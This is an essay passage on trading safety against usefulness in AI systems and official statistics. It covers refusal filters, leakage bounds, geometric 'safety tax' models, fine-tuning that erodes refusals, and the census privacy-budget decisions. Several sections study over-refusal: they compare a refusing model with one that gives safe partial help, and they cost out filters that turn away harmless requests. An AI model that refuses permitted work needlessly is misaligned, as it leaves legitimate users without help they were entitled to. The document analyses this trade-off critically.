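The premise of a single answering rate is the easiest to drop. The guarantee would still hold for single questions if the system set $t$ for each one from that question's own worst-case leakage. A question that leaks at most 0.05 nats would then always get an answer. The loss on harmless questions comes from using one rate for every question, so it is avoidable in principle, though the developer would need a good estimate of each question's leakage, which is hard to get.

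### Is a withheld answer worth nothing?

A system can usually offer something more useful than an empty message. Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of an OpenAI model that were meant to differ only in their safety training. One learned to refuse, and the other learned to give as much help as the safety rules allow. People who compared the answers found the second version more helpful in 53% of cases and the first in 30%. They rated 90% of the second version's answers safe, compared with 87% of the first's. So at least some of the helpfulness lost through plain refusal was avoidable.

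*OpenSafeIntent* (2026) tests models on benign, dual-use and malicious versions of the same task. When a model answered both the benign and dual-use versions safely, its dual-use answer scored 0.04 lower on usefulness than the benign one. The average dual-use score was 0.48, mainly because unsafe answers lose credit. The small drop may be partly a selection effect, since models probably stay safe most often on tasks with an obvious safe answer.

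Graders in both studies judged each answer by itself, but Glukhov and colleagues' attacker combines many answers. Suppose a partial answer is half as useful as a full one and leaks 0.04 nats. If the limit for one question is 0.1 nats, the system could always give the partial answer and keep half the usefulness. If ten questions share that limit, each may leak 0.01 nats on average, so the system could give partial answers only a quarter of the time. It would keep 12.5% of the usefulness, which is 25 times as much as 0.5%, but the loss would still be severe.

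### Does the limit have to cover every user?

Some legitimate users need exactly what an attacker needs. If the system sees identical requests from a vaccine researcher and an attacker, it has to treat them the same way, so giving more help to one means giving more help to the other. Training can't change that, but more information about the user might.

*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) proposes giving sensitive answers only to verified users. An identity check, which costs under $2, might be enough for moderately risky material, while the riskiest would require something like a biosafety certificate. If the developer asks for verification only where the model would otherwise refuse, legitimate users are no worse off, because they can still accept the refusal. Requiring verification for material that is now freely available would burden them. Wybitul estimates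 that a rule covering every question about pathogens would affect 0.85% of queries overall, though it might affect most queries from microbiologists.

Under verification, a developer no longer guarantees a limit on leakage to every attacker and instead relies on the average being low. Suppose 60% of legitimate users get verified and receive full answers, and everyone else gets an answer 5% of the time. Usefulness rises from 5% to 62%. If 5% of attackers also pass the check, expected leakage to those attackers is 2 nats instead of 0.1, and the average over all attackers roughly doubles, to 0.195 nats. A developer might well accept that for most dual-use chemistry. It is much harder to give up a limit that covers everyone when the risk is a pandemic pathogen, because one success could be enough.

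*Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) uses game theory to study when an AI can help a defender without helping an attacker. In one game, a treasure is in one of two places, and each player picks a place to search. If only one player picks the right place, that player gets the whole treasure. Otherwise they split it. Without advice, each player expects half. If the AI tells only the defender where the treasure is, the defender expects three quarters. If both players can hear the advice, each expects half again, so the AI can't help the defender.

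In another game, public advice does help. There are four equally likely situations: in two, only the defender's choice affects the result, and in the other two, only the attacker's does. An AI that always reveals the situation gives the defender an average payoff of one half, the same as if it said nothing. An AI that reveals the situation only when the defender's choice matters raises this to three quarters, without needing to know who is listening. Testing only full disclosure would make the trade-off look unavoidable in this game, even though the AI can help the defender by revealing less.

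The paper's main theorem covers zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. It shows that if the AI's advice is public and always gives the defender enough information to find their best strategy, then the attacker can find theirs too, in every game. This is because anyone who knows the defender's best strategy can find the attacker's by solving a set of linear equations, which is thought to be much easier than finding it from scratch.

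The theorem's definition of harm is a little odd, though. In a zero-sum game, a defender who plays the best strategy is guaranteed at least a certain result whatever the attacker does, so a better-informed attacker can't push them below it. The people at risk are defenders who never saw the advice or couldn't act on it.

Glukhov and colleagues also derive a bound for every possible censorship mechanism. The information a legitimate user gains is at most ε plus two terms. The first is the uncertainty about the user's question that would remain for someone who knew the answer to the attacker's question. The second is the information that the responses give attackers in favour of harmless conclusions. If the user wants to know something unrelated to the attacker's question, the first term is large and the bound hardly restricts the model. If both want the same true answer, the first term is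 zero and the second is unlikely to help, so the user can learn little more than ε. Safety then has to reduce usefulness, but only for questions where the useful and the dangerous knowledge are the same.

### Safety and capability as directions

Young derives a frontier from the assumption behind the tax rate, that safety and capabilities are directions in the model's activations. Let $v^*$ be the safety direction and $c$ the direction of one capability, both of length one. Alignment shifts the activations by some vector δ. The safety gain is how far δ goes along $v^*$, and the capability change is how far it goes along $c$:

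$$\Delta_S = v^* \cdot \delta, \qquad \Delta_C = c \cdot \delta.$$

The argument also assumes that the shift can't be longer than a budget $B$, which stands for the KL penalty in training.

Let α be the angle between $v^*$ and $c$. If the shift goes a distance $\Delta_C$ along $c$, it can go at most $\sqrt{B^2-\Delta_C^2}$ at right angles to $c$. The safety direction has a component of $\cos\alpha$ along $c$ and $\sin\alpha$ at right angles to it. The largest possible safety gain is therefore

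$$\Delta_S = \Delta_C\cos\alpha + \sin\alpha\,\sqrt{B^2-\Delta_C^2}.$$

The table gives this for two angles and a budget of 1.

| Capability change | Largest safety gain at 60° | Largest safety gain at 120° |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −0.5 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| +0.5 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| +1 | 0.50 | −0.50 |

The safest possible shift raises capability by 0.5 at 60° and lowers it by 0.5 at 120°. Young's tax rate for a single capability, $\cos^2\alpha$, is 0.25 in both cases because squaring removes the sign, so the rate doesn't show whether capability rose or fell.

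It does correctly give the safety available with no change in capability, $B\sqrt{1-\tau}$, or 0.87 in both columns. This number is useful at 120°, where a developer can get 87% of the possible safety without losing capability and has to give up capability only for the rest. It is irrelevant at 60°, because no developer would insist on holding capability fixed when safety training could improve it.

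The second version of Young's paper, from March 2026, doesn't solve this problem. It describes an angle near zero as the hard case, in which safety gains reduce capability nearly one-to-one. But at zero the formula reduces to $\Delta_S = \Delta_C$, so the two rise together. The hard case is 180°, where $\Delta_S = -\Delta_C$. The paper does include a "negative tax" result, in which a capability improvement can add to safety when the directions agree, but it still predicts that each capability will decline in proportion to its squared overlap with safety.

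The simplest fix is to report the cosine itself, with its sign. With several capabilities, a developer would need one cosine for each. Moving towards safety can improve capabilities even when the tax rate is 1. For example, if the safety direction is midway between the directions of two unrelated capabilities, it lies entirely within the space they span, so the tax rate is 1, but moving along it improves both.

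### Would larger models pay less?

Young divides the tax rate into two parts. One comes from *intrinsic* overlap, where a task and safety draw on the same skill. For example, writing persuasively and writing manipulatively both involve working out what a reader believes and which emotions to appeal to. The other comes from crowding. A model represents more features than its activations have dimensions, so even unrelated features end up slightly aligned.

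The crowding part shrinks as the number of dimensions $d$ grows. A randomly chosen safety direction has an average squared projection of $m/d$ onto the space spanned by $m$ unrelated capabilities. With 400 capabilities, that is 0.1 in a model with 4,000 dimensions and 0.01 in one with 40,000. An intrinsic overlap with a cosine of 0.5 contributes 0.25 in both models. If the number of capabilities grows in proportion to $d$, the crowding part doesn't shrink.

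The improvement would be slow in any case, because at a fixed number of layers, a model with ten times as many dimensions has roughly a hundred times as many parameters.

To test the claim, Young proposes measuring the overlap between safety and each task across a family of models of increasing size. Overlaps that keep falling as the models grow would be due to crowding, and those that level off would be intrinsic. Young expects arithmetic and translation to be in the first group and persuasive writing and chemistry in the second. The next step would be to train the models for safety and check whether the overlaps predicted the changes in capability, using signed cosines to recognise gains.

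Measuring the crowding part for a single task would be difficult. In 4,000 dimensions, two unrelated directions have a typical cosine of about 0.016, so small errors in estimating either direction could hide the trend. It would also help to use models that share training data and methods, since differences in either could change the overlap on their own. Young reports no such experiment and explicitly does not count the theory's agreement with earlier findings as evidence for it.

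### Are there such directions?

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, looked for parts of five open models that affected only safety. They first found the directions in which alignment or safety training had changed the weights most. Then they trained the models on maths problems with harmful examples mixed in, and removed the part of the resulting change along those directions. Harmfulness fell, but so did maths ability. Removing random directions reduced harmfulness at a similar rate and lowered maths ability less. Harmful and harmless prompts also produced overlapping patterns of activations.

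These results count against the idea that a developer can find a separate safety component and adjust it freely, but they don't show that safety must reduce usefulness. Niu and colleagues' restricted training made models much safer with little loss on most benchmarks, even though it also relied on linear directions. One study failed to isolate safety along the directions it tested, but other directions might work.

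Angles measured before training may also stop being accurate during it. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, study the reverse problem, in which training for a capability damages safety. Suppose that the first training step is at right angles to every direction that matters for safety. The slope of the training objective changes as the model moves, so later steps can bend towards those directions. Under certain conditions, the movement along them grows at least as fast as the square of training time $t$. The safety loss grows with the square of that movement, so early in training it is at least proportional to

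$$t^4.$$

Doubling the training time multiplies this minimum by 16, though the actual damage may grow faster or slower. Springer and colleagues' claim that the loss is inevitable holds only if the path bends strongly enough towards the sensitive directions. They didn't check this condition directly because calculating the bend would have taken too much computation for the models they tested. They did find that safety was sensitive to relatively few directions, as the theory requires. Their analysis is a good reason to distrust a guarantee based on the first step alone. A method that kept updating the protected directions might still avoid the damage.

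*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) explains the same kind of damage differently. It reports that fine-tuning on harmless data leaves the model's internal representation of safety in place but disrupts how the late layers use it to produce a refusal. If so, measuring only the safety direction could show it intact in a model that had stopped refusing.

### Limits in fine-tuning

Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, consider a developer who trains an aligned model on a new task and mixes in safety examples to preserve its behaviour. The strength parameter λ is the weight on the safety examples. They prove that the loss on the new task, compared with the best possible model, is at most

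$$\lambda \sum_{x \,\in\, \text{both sets}} \hat D(x)\, D\big(\hat\mu(x)\,\Vert\,\mu_f(x)\big).$$

The sum covers prompts that appear in both sets. For each one, $\hat D(x)$ is its share of the safety examples, and the KL divergence measures how much the desired safety answers, $\hat\mu(x)$, differ from the desired task answers, $\mu_f(x)$. If a tenth of the safety examples use shared prompts, the divergence on those prompts is 2 nats, and λ is 0.5, then the loss is at most 0.1 nats. If the sets share no prompts, the bound is zero.

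They also prove that safety holds up better when the safety examples resemble the original alignment data, which the developer may not have. Another strategy is to keep the weights close to those of the aligned model. In their experiments with Llama-2-7B, this preserved alignment but limited how much the model could learn of the new task.

Despite the paper's title, its four theorems don't prove that any loss is unavoidable. That would take a lower bound, and all four are upper bounds, which only limit how large the loss can be. The bound is zero when the task and safety data share no prompts, but this assumes a model flexible enough to follow the task data on the task's prompts and the safety data everywhere else. Real models generalise from one prompt to similar ones, so they can lose capability even without shared prompts.

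The experiments provide little evidence about safety itself, because the model wasn't learning to refuse anything. Chen and colleagues used Orca, a set of general instructions and answers, as their alignment data, so their "safety" loss measured how well the model still imitated Orca. Training on code changes, which have little in common with Orca's prompts, led to the smallest loss on the new task. This result fits the theory about overlapping data.

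Some loss of usefulness is unavoidable when the safety examples and the task examples require opposite responses to the same prompt. Suppose the safety examples always refuse it and the task examples always answer it. A model that refuses with probability $p$ has a loss of at least $-\ln(1-p)$ nats on the task answer, which is 2.3 nats at a refusal rate of 90%. Better training can't lower this minimum. The developer would have to change what one set requires, for instance by accepting a partial answer or giving the model a reliable way to tell which user is asking.

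## How should a point on the frontier be chosen?

Like Li and Li's efficient frontier, a frontier of safety and usefulness lets a developer discard the dominated options, but someone still has to choose among the rest.

One rule is to set a ceiling on risk and take the most useful option below it. Duncan and colleagues did this when they chose the weakest noise that kept a snooper's expected error above a fixed level. Another rule is to keep adding protection until one more unit costs as much as it is worth. If $C(r)$ is the usefulness lost at residual risk $r$, and $v$ is the value of reducing risk by one unit, the developer stops where

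$$-C'(r) = v.$$

A ceiling is easier to use because nobody has to decide how many refusals it is worth accepting to prevent one harm, but every ceiling implies a range for that number. Suppose the last step needed to meet the ceiling adds 1,000 refusals per harm prevented, and the next step would add 5,000. Whoever set the ceiling has in effect valued preventing a harm at between 1,000 and 5,000 refusals. The rules also differ when the same protection starts to require fewer refusals. A developer with a fixed ceiling takes the whole improvement as extra usefulness, while one who follows the marginal rule may add more protection.

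### What is privacy worth?

In *An Economic Analysis of Privacy Protection and Statistical Accuracy as Social Choices*, Abowd and Schmutte (2018) apply the marginal rule to official statistics. They measure privacy loss by ε and accuracy by $I$, the negative of the expected squared error from the privacy noise, so perfect accuracy is zero. Their production frontier gives the highest accuracy an agency can reach at each ε. Its slope is the accuracy gained per unit of additional privacy loss, which shrinks as ε grows.

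Each person $i$ loses $k_i$ from a unit of privacy loss and gains $b_i$ from a unit of accuracy. The total benefit is highest where

$$\frac{dI}{d\varepsilon} = \frac{\sum_i k_i}{\sum_i b_i}.$$

The right-hand side is the extra accuracy that people as a group would want in return for one more unit of privacy loss. The sums cover everybody because accuracy and privacy are public goods here. Everyone gets the same statistics and the same guarantee, and nobody can choose a stricter ε for themselves.

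One of Abowd and Schmutte's examples is Title I, a US programme that funds school districts according to how many disadvantaged children they have. If an agency adds Laplace noise to the count in each of 13,000 districts, the total squared error is 26,000/ε², and the slope of the frontier is 52,000/ε³. An error of one child shifts a district's funding by roughly $4,500. They value privacy at $1,400 per child per unit of ε, based on a government estimate of what identity theft costs a victim, and apply this value to 46 million children.

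| How the agency chooses ε | ε | Typical error in a district's funding | Error per student |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal weight on privacy and accuracy | 2.52 | $2,509 | About 70 cents |
| Weight of 0.15 on privacy relative to accuracy | 4.74 | $1,334 | About 38 cents |
| A strict value of the kind privacy advocates recommend | 0.1 | About $63,000 | About $18 |

The optimal ε varies with the cube root of the relative weight, so halving ε takes an eightfold increase in the weight on privacy. An agency that chose an ε of 0.1 would be weighting privacy about 16,000 times as heavily as in the first row.

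The result of the equal weighting depends on the unit of currency, because the calculation counts privacy loss in dollars but misallocated funding in squared dollars. In thousands of dollars, the same inputs give an ε of 0.25 and a typical error of about $25,000. The $1,400 figure is also doubtful, because it treats each unit of ε as costing every child as much as a whole identity theft. If the true figure were $14, the optimal ε in the first row would be 11.7.

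Abowd and Schmutte offer the example only as an illustration and admit that preferences are poorly known. Experiments have measured what people want in return for giving data to companies, but reveal little about how much they mind what a stranger could infer from published statistics. There is also "virtually no evidence on the social value of public statistics". An agency would need to know both values to apply the marginal rule, and nobody has established them yet.

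### The 2020 census

The US Census Bureau had to choose an ε anyway. It published more than 7.7 billion statistics from the 2010 census, about 25 for each person counted. Each independent statistic is an equation, and with enough equations someone can solve for the individual records. According to the Bureau's *Preliminary Research into Alternatives and Supplements to Differential Privacy*, internal research in 2017 found that the 2010 protections could no longer prevent this kind of attack. The Bureau announced that year that it would use differential privacy for the 2020 census.

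A committee made up only of senior career executives chose ε, according to the Census Bureau's *New DAS Phase*. The Bureau released trial versions based on 2010 data for users to test. The table gives the ε for the data used to redraw voting districts.

| Version | People | Housing | Total ε |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First four trial versions | 4.0 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| April 2021 trial version | 10.3 | 1.9 | 12.2 |
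| Final choice, June 2021 | 17.14 | 2.47 | 19.61 |

The Census Bureau's *New Demonstration Data Will Feature Higher Privacy-loss Budget, Satisfies Redistricting Accuracy Targets* (2021) reports that the April figures followed more than 600 test runs. The California Department of Finance's *Disclosure Avoidance Through Differential Privacy* describes the accuracy target the Bureau tuned the system to meet. In any area with at least 500 people, the share of the largest racial or ethnic group had to be within 5 percentage points of the original count at least 95% of the time. This is similar to the ceiling rule, but it sets a minimum for usefulness instead of a maximum for risk.

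Users then asked for more accurate data on towns, tribal areas, racial and ethnic groups, and housing occupancy. The Census Bureau (2021) raised ε again, but refused requests for nearly perfect data on individual blocks because these would have made the protection unworkable. Every change it listed responded to complaints about accuracy or bias. Organisations speak for the people who use census data, but most of the people in the data have probably never heard of ε.

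Some critics objected to the loss of accuracy, and others to the weakness of the privacy guarantee. Alabama sued to stop the Bureau from using differential privacy on the redistricting data, claiming that it would make the numbers inaccurate. Steven Ruggles, a demographer at the University of Minnesota, told News Center Maine that the inventors of differential privacy would consider such a high ε "pointless". Taken at face value, an ε of 19.61 lets one person's data change the probability of an output by a factor of about 330 million.

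That factor is a worst case over all the redistricting statistics together, and a real attacker may learn far less. But a bound that loose guarantees little protection, so at such values the noise has to be tested against simulated attacks, much as older methods are.

John Abowd, then the Bureau's chief scientist, went further in *Official Statistics at the Crossroads* (2021), arguing that differential privacy and similar methods dominate the traditional ones, so an agency could gain privacy, accuracy or both by switching. His argument depends on measuring risk by ε. Grouping and rounding use no randomness, so they have no finite ε unless they remove all the information. Muralidhar and Domingo-Ferrer replied in *A Rejoinder to Garfinkel* (2023) that properly used traditional methods can prevent reconstruction, and that someone who has reconstructed a record still doesn't know whose it is.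 If risk instead means the chance of correctly naming a person, only tests can show which method is better.

In June 2026, the Bureau's parent department, the Department of Commerce, overruled the approach. Its *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) bans random noise in all new statistics from the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis, though the 2020 results stand. The two agencies must instead coarsen the data, for example by rounding or grouping, and may withhold figures only as a last resort. The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) defends the ban by citing concerns that noise had raised about accuracy and trust, but concedes that the permitted methods can reduce detail, especially for small areas and groups.

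In August the Bureau indefinitely delayed the 2025 one-year estimates from its largest household survey. The Census Project (2026), a coalition of more than 800 organisations, blamed the order for the delay. The Association of Public Data Users argues in *Explaining Department Administrative Order “Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products”* (2026) that rounding is often less accurate than modern methods of adding noise. It also points out that 33 counties in Kansas have fewer than 4,000 people, so even county figures may be hard to publish.

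The department chose a point on the frontier by putting accuracy first, as a government is entitled to do. It also banned a whole class of methods. Removing options can't improve the best available trade-off unless noise has a drawback that the chart leaves out. According to Brookings' *What's the noise?*, supporters of the ban find noise less transparent and harder to understand than rounding and grouping. If that matters, an agency could measure users' trust and weigh it against the lost detail.

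### Thinking and acting

In *Risk-Utility Paradigms for Statistical Disclosure Limitation* (2011), the statisticians Lawrence Cox, Alan Karr and Satkartar Kinney warned against expecting too much from such charts. They argued from three cases: transparency about methods, tables of figures, and survey weights, which record how many people each respondent represents.

*Disclosure Risk and Data Quality* (2011), a companion paper by Cox, explains the difficulty with tables. Many agencies treat a count as risky if it is above zero but below some threshold, such as 5. Suppose a table divides 100 people into categories, with 90 of them in one category. If every other count is zero or at least 5, the table passes this rule, although a snooper who knows that someone is among the 100 can guess their category with 90% accuracy. A table with 2 people in some category fails, even though the same snooper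 would have only a 2% chance of being right if they guessed that category.

Quality is also hard to reduce to a number. If the figures in a table are rounded to the nearest 5, 3 and 4 both become 5, but so does their total of 7, and the table no longer adds up. A chart that measured only the error in each figure would not show this. Cox adds that agencies often check a handful of important estimates by hand and adjust the data until they feel comfortable, a procedure that nobody else can reproduce.

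An option's position on the chart can also depend on whether the agency publishes how it altered the data. Users need this information to draw correct conclusions, but a snooper can use it too, so publishing it can move the option on both axes.

Abowd's work answers part of this criticism. With differential privacy, an agency can publish the method and all its settings without weakening the privacy guarantee, and in simple cases it can calculate how accuracy varies with ε. Abowd and Schmutte also give a rule for choosing a point, which a chart alone does not provide. But applying the rule requires knowing how much privacy and accuracy are each worth, and Abowd acknowledged in 2021 that statisticians lacked a full set of tools for balancing the two. The criticism applies more strongly to AI, because developers have no equivalent of ε. A chart can still show that an option is dominated, which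 is a sound reason to reject it.

### An AI filter

Suppose, with invented numbers, that three harms occur per million requests without a filter. The filter prevents two of them but refuses an extra 0.4% of requests, all of them harmless. That is 4,000 refusals per million requests, or 2,000 for each harm prevented. If an average refusal costs the user 50 cents in lost time, the filter costs $1,000 per harm prevented.

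If the harm is a minor fraud that costs the victim $300, the filter isn't worth using at this strength, though a looser setting might be. The strict setting in the table is the filter just described.

| Setting | Harms left per million requests | Added refusals per million requests | Cost of each further harm prevented |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No filter | 3.0 | 0 | – |
| Loose | 1.8 | 600 | $250 |
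| Medium | 1.3 | 1,600 | $1,000 |
| Strict | 1.0 | 4,000 | $4,000 |

If each fraud does $300 of damage, the marginal rule selects the loose setting, which costs $250 per fraud prevented, because moving to the medium setting costs $1,000 per additional fraud prevented. If each fraud does $1,500 of damage, the rule selects the medium setting. The strict setting's average cost of $1,000 per fraud prevented is also below $1,500, but moving from medium to strict costs $1,200 and prevents only $450 worth of fraud. An average such as 2,000 refusals per harm prevented can therefore be used to judge whether a filter is better than nothing, but not how strict to make it.

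Under a ceiling of 1.5 harms per million requests, the developer would choose the medium setting in both cases. When the harm is a $300 fraud, that setting costs $1,000 for each of the last few frauds it prevents. The developer could instead drop the filter and compensate every victim. This would cost $900 per million requests, less than half the $2,000 that the strict filter costs users.

People who are killed cannot be compensated. Suppose the harm is now a dangerous answer about weapons, which has a small chance of leading to an attack that kills 10,000 people. At $10 million per death, the attack would cost $100 billion. The step from medium to strict costs $4,000 per dangerous answer prevented, so it is worth taking if more than one such answer in 25 million leads to an attack.

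Nobody knows this probability. If estimates range from one in a billion to one in a million, preventing one answer is worth between $100 and $100,000. Even the loose setting isn't worth using at $100, but the strict one is well worth using at $100,000.

One response is to assign a probability to each estimate. *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (Hansson, 2004) describes this as the Bayesian ideal, under which every statement about the world has a definite probability. If the two extreme estimates are equally likely, preventing an answer is worth about $50,000 on average. The strict setting is better on average even if the pessimistic estimate has only about a 4% chance of being right. This may be a good reason to be strict, but it leaves the decision almost entirely to whoever supplies the pessimistic estimate.

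A developer who counts unlikely disasters from dangerous answers also has to count unlikely benefits lost to refusals. Suppose one refused biology question in ten million delays a treatment worth $1 billion. This adds $100 to the average cost of a refusal, and the step from medium to strict then costs about $800,000 per dangerous answer prevented, far more than $50,000.

Choosing a point by averages also assumes risk neutrality. Thoma (2024) objects in *Cost‐Effectiveness Analysis of Risky Health Interventions* that judging treatments by expected cost imposes this attitude on patients who may not share it. Similarly, many people would give up more than the average loss to avoid a small chance of a catastrophe, and the marginal rule would have to include that preference.

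The developer can express this more simply as a ceiling on risk. Say it wants at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of an attack each year and handles 10 billion requests a year. The strict filter leaves 10,000 dangerous answers. If one dangerous answer in a billion leads to an attack, the yearly chance with that filter is 1 in 100,000, and the developer could meet the ceiling without any filter. If one in a million does, the chance is about 1% even with the strict filter, so no setting in the table is acceptable and the developer needs another measure, such as verifying users or withholding the whole subject.

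So a ceiling still requires a probability, but it lets the developer plan for the pessimistic estimate without calculating an average that nobody would trust. Some people would go further and say that no number of inconveniences can outweigh a death. Taken literally, this would rule out any answer with the slightest chance of contributing to one, so they too need to set a level of risk low enough to ignore. The marginal rule seems right for frequent harms of known severity, and a ceiling for catastrophes, provided someone also checks how much usefulness the ceiling sacrifices.

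### Who pays and who decides

These totals count every refusal equally, whoever receives it. If 4,000 people receive one refusal each, they each lose 50 cents, but if 20 laboratories receive 200 each, they may give up on the model. Losses can also differ across languages, as Yoon and colleagues found for two large models. Statistical agencies have a harder version of this problem, because the people who most need protection also lose the most from it. According to Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss*, a Census Bureau official said in August 2026 that small groups were the hardest to protect and "get hurt the most by disclosure avoidance".

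The developer bears only part of the harm from refusing legitimate requests or from allowing misuse. It loses money when refused customers leave, but may never hear from the victim of a fraud, so it has a reason to make a fraud filter too loose. It could have a reason to make a weapons filter too strict, because an attack traced to its model might ruin the company, while nobody would ever trace a delayed medical treatment to a refusal.

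This is an argument against leaving the whole decision to developers, though they know their models best and can correct a mistake quickly, as Anthropic did when it retrained Fable 5's biology filter within months. A government can claim to speak for potential victims who never agreed to the risk, but it may know less about what a filter can do. The Data Foundation, discussing the Commerce order, says that policy sets the direction and the methods determine what is achievable.

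The procedure for choosing a point matters too. Before settling ε for the 2020 census, the Bureau published trial data, and when it announced its choice in June 2021, it explained why it had refused to make block-level figures nearly perfect. The 2026 order took effect at once without public comment, according to Georgetown CCF's *Change to Census Data Processing Methods Threatens Health Policy Research* (2026), and overrode the agencies' own experts. For AI, a public body could reasonably set ceilings on the gravest harms and let developers choose how to meet them, provided they publish both the harm prevented and the refusals added. This arrangement would be weak on measurement, because the public body would depend heavily on tests that developers run on their own models. It would also have little reason to notice if a ceiling were needlessly strict.

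### Competition between developers

A filter's value also depends on what other companies do. If a rival offers a similar model without a filter, attackers can switch to it. Suppose nine tenths of the harms that the strict filter blocks happen anyway on the rival's model. The filter then prevents 0.2 harms per million requests instead of 2, with 20,000 refusals for each harm prevented. Some refused users will also switch, so they lose less, but the careful developer loses them as customers. Each company may then have a reason to loosen its filter, even if all of them would prefer every filter to be strict.

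Economists would expect this, because the safety a filter provides is partly a public good. *Suboptimal Provision of Privacy and Statistical Accuracy When They are Public Goods* (2019) considers the same kind of problem for published statistics. A ceiling that applied to every developer would remove the advantage of having the loosest filter. It would do less about models that anyone can download and run without a filter, or about developers in countries that don't enforce it.

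Competition also gives companies a strong reason to build more precise classifiers, because needless refusals lose them customers. A rule that required every company to use a particular kind of filter would weaken that incentive and could lock in a crude method. A rule that capped the harm but let companies choose the method would preserve the incentive, because the company that met the cap with the fewest refusals would win the customers.
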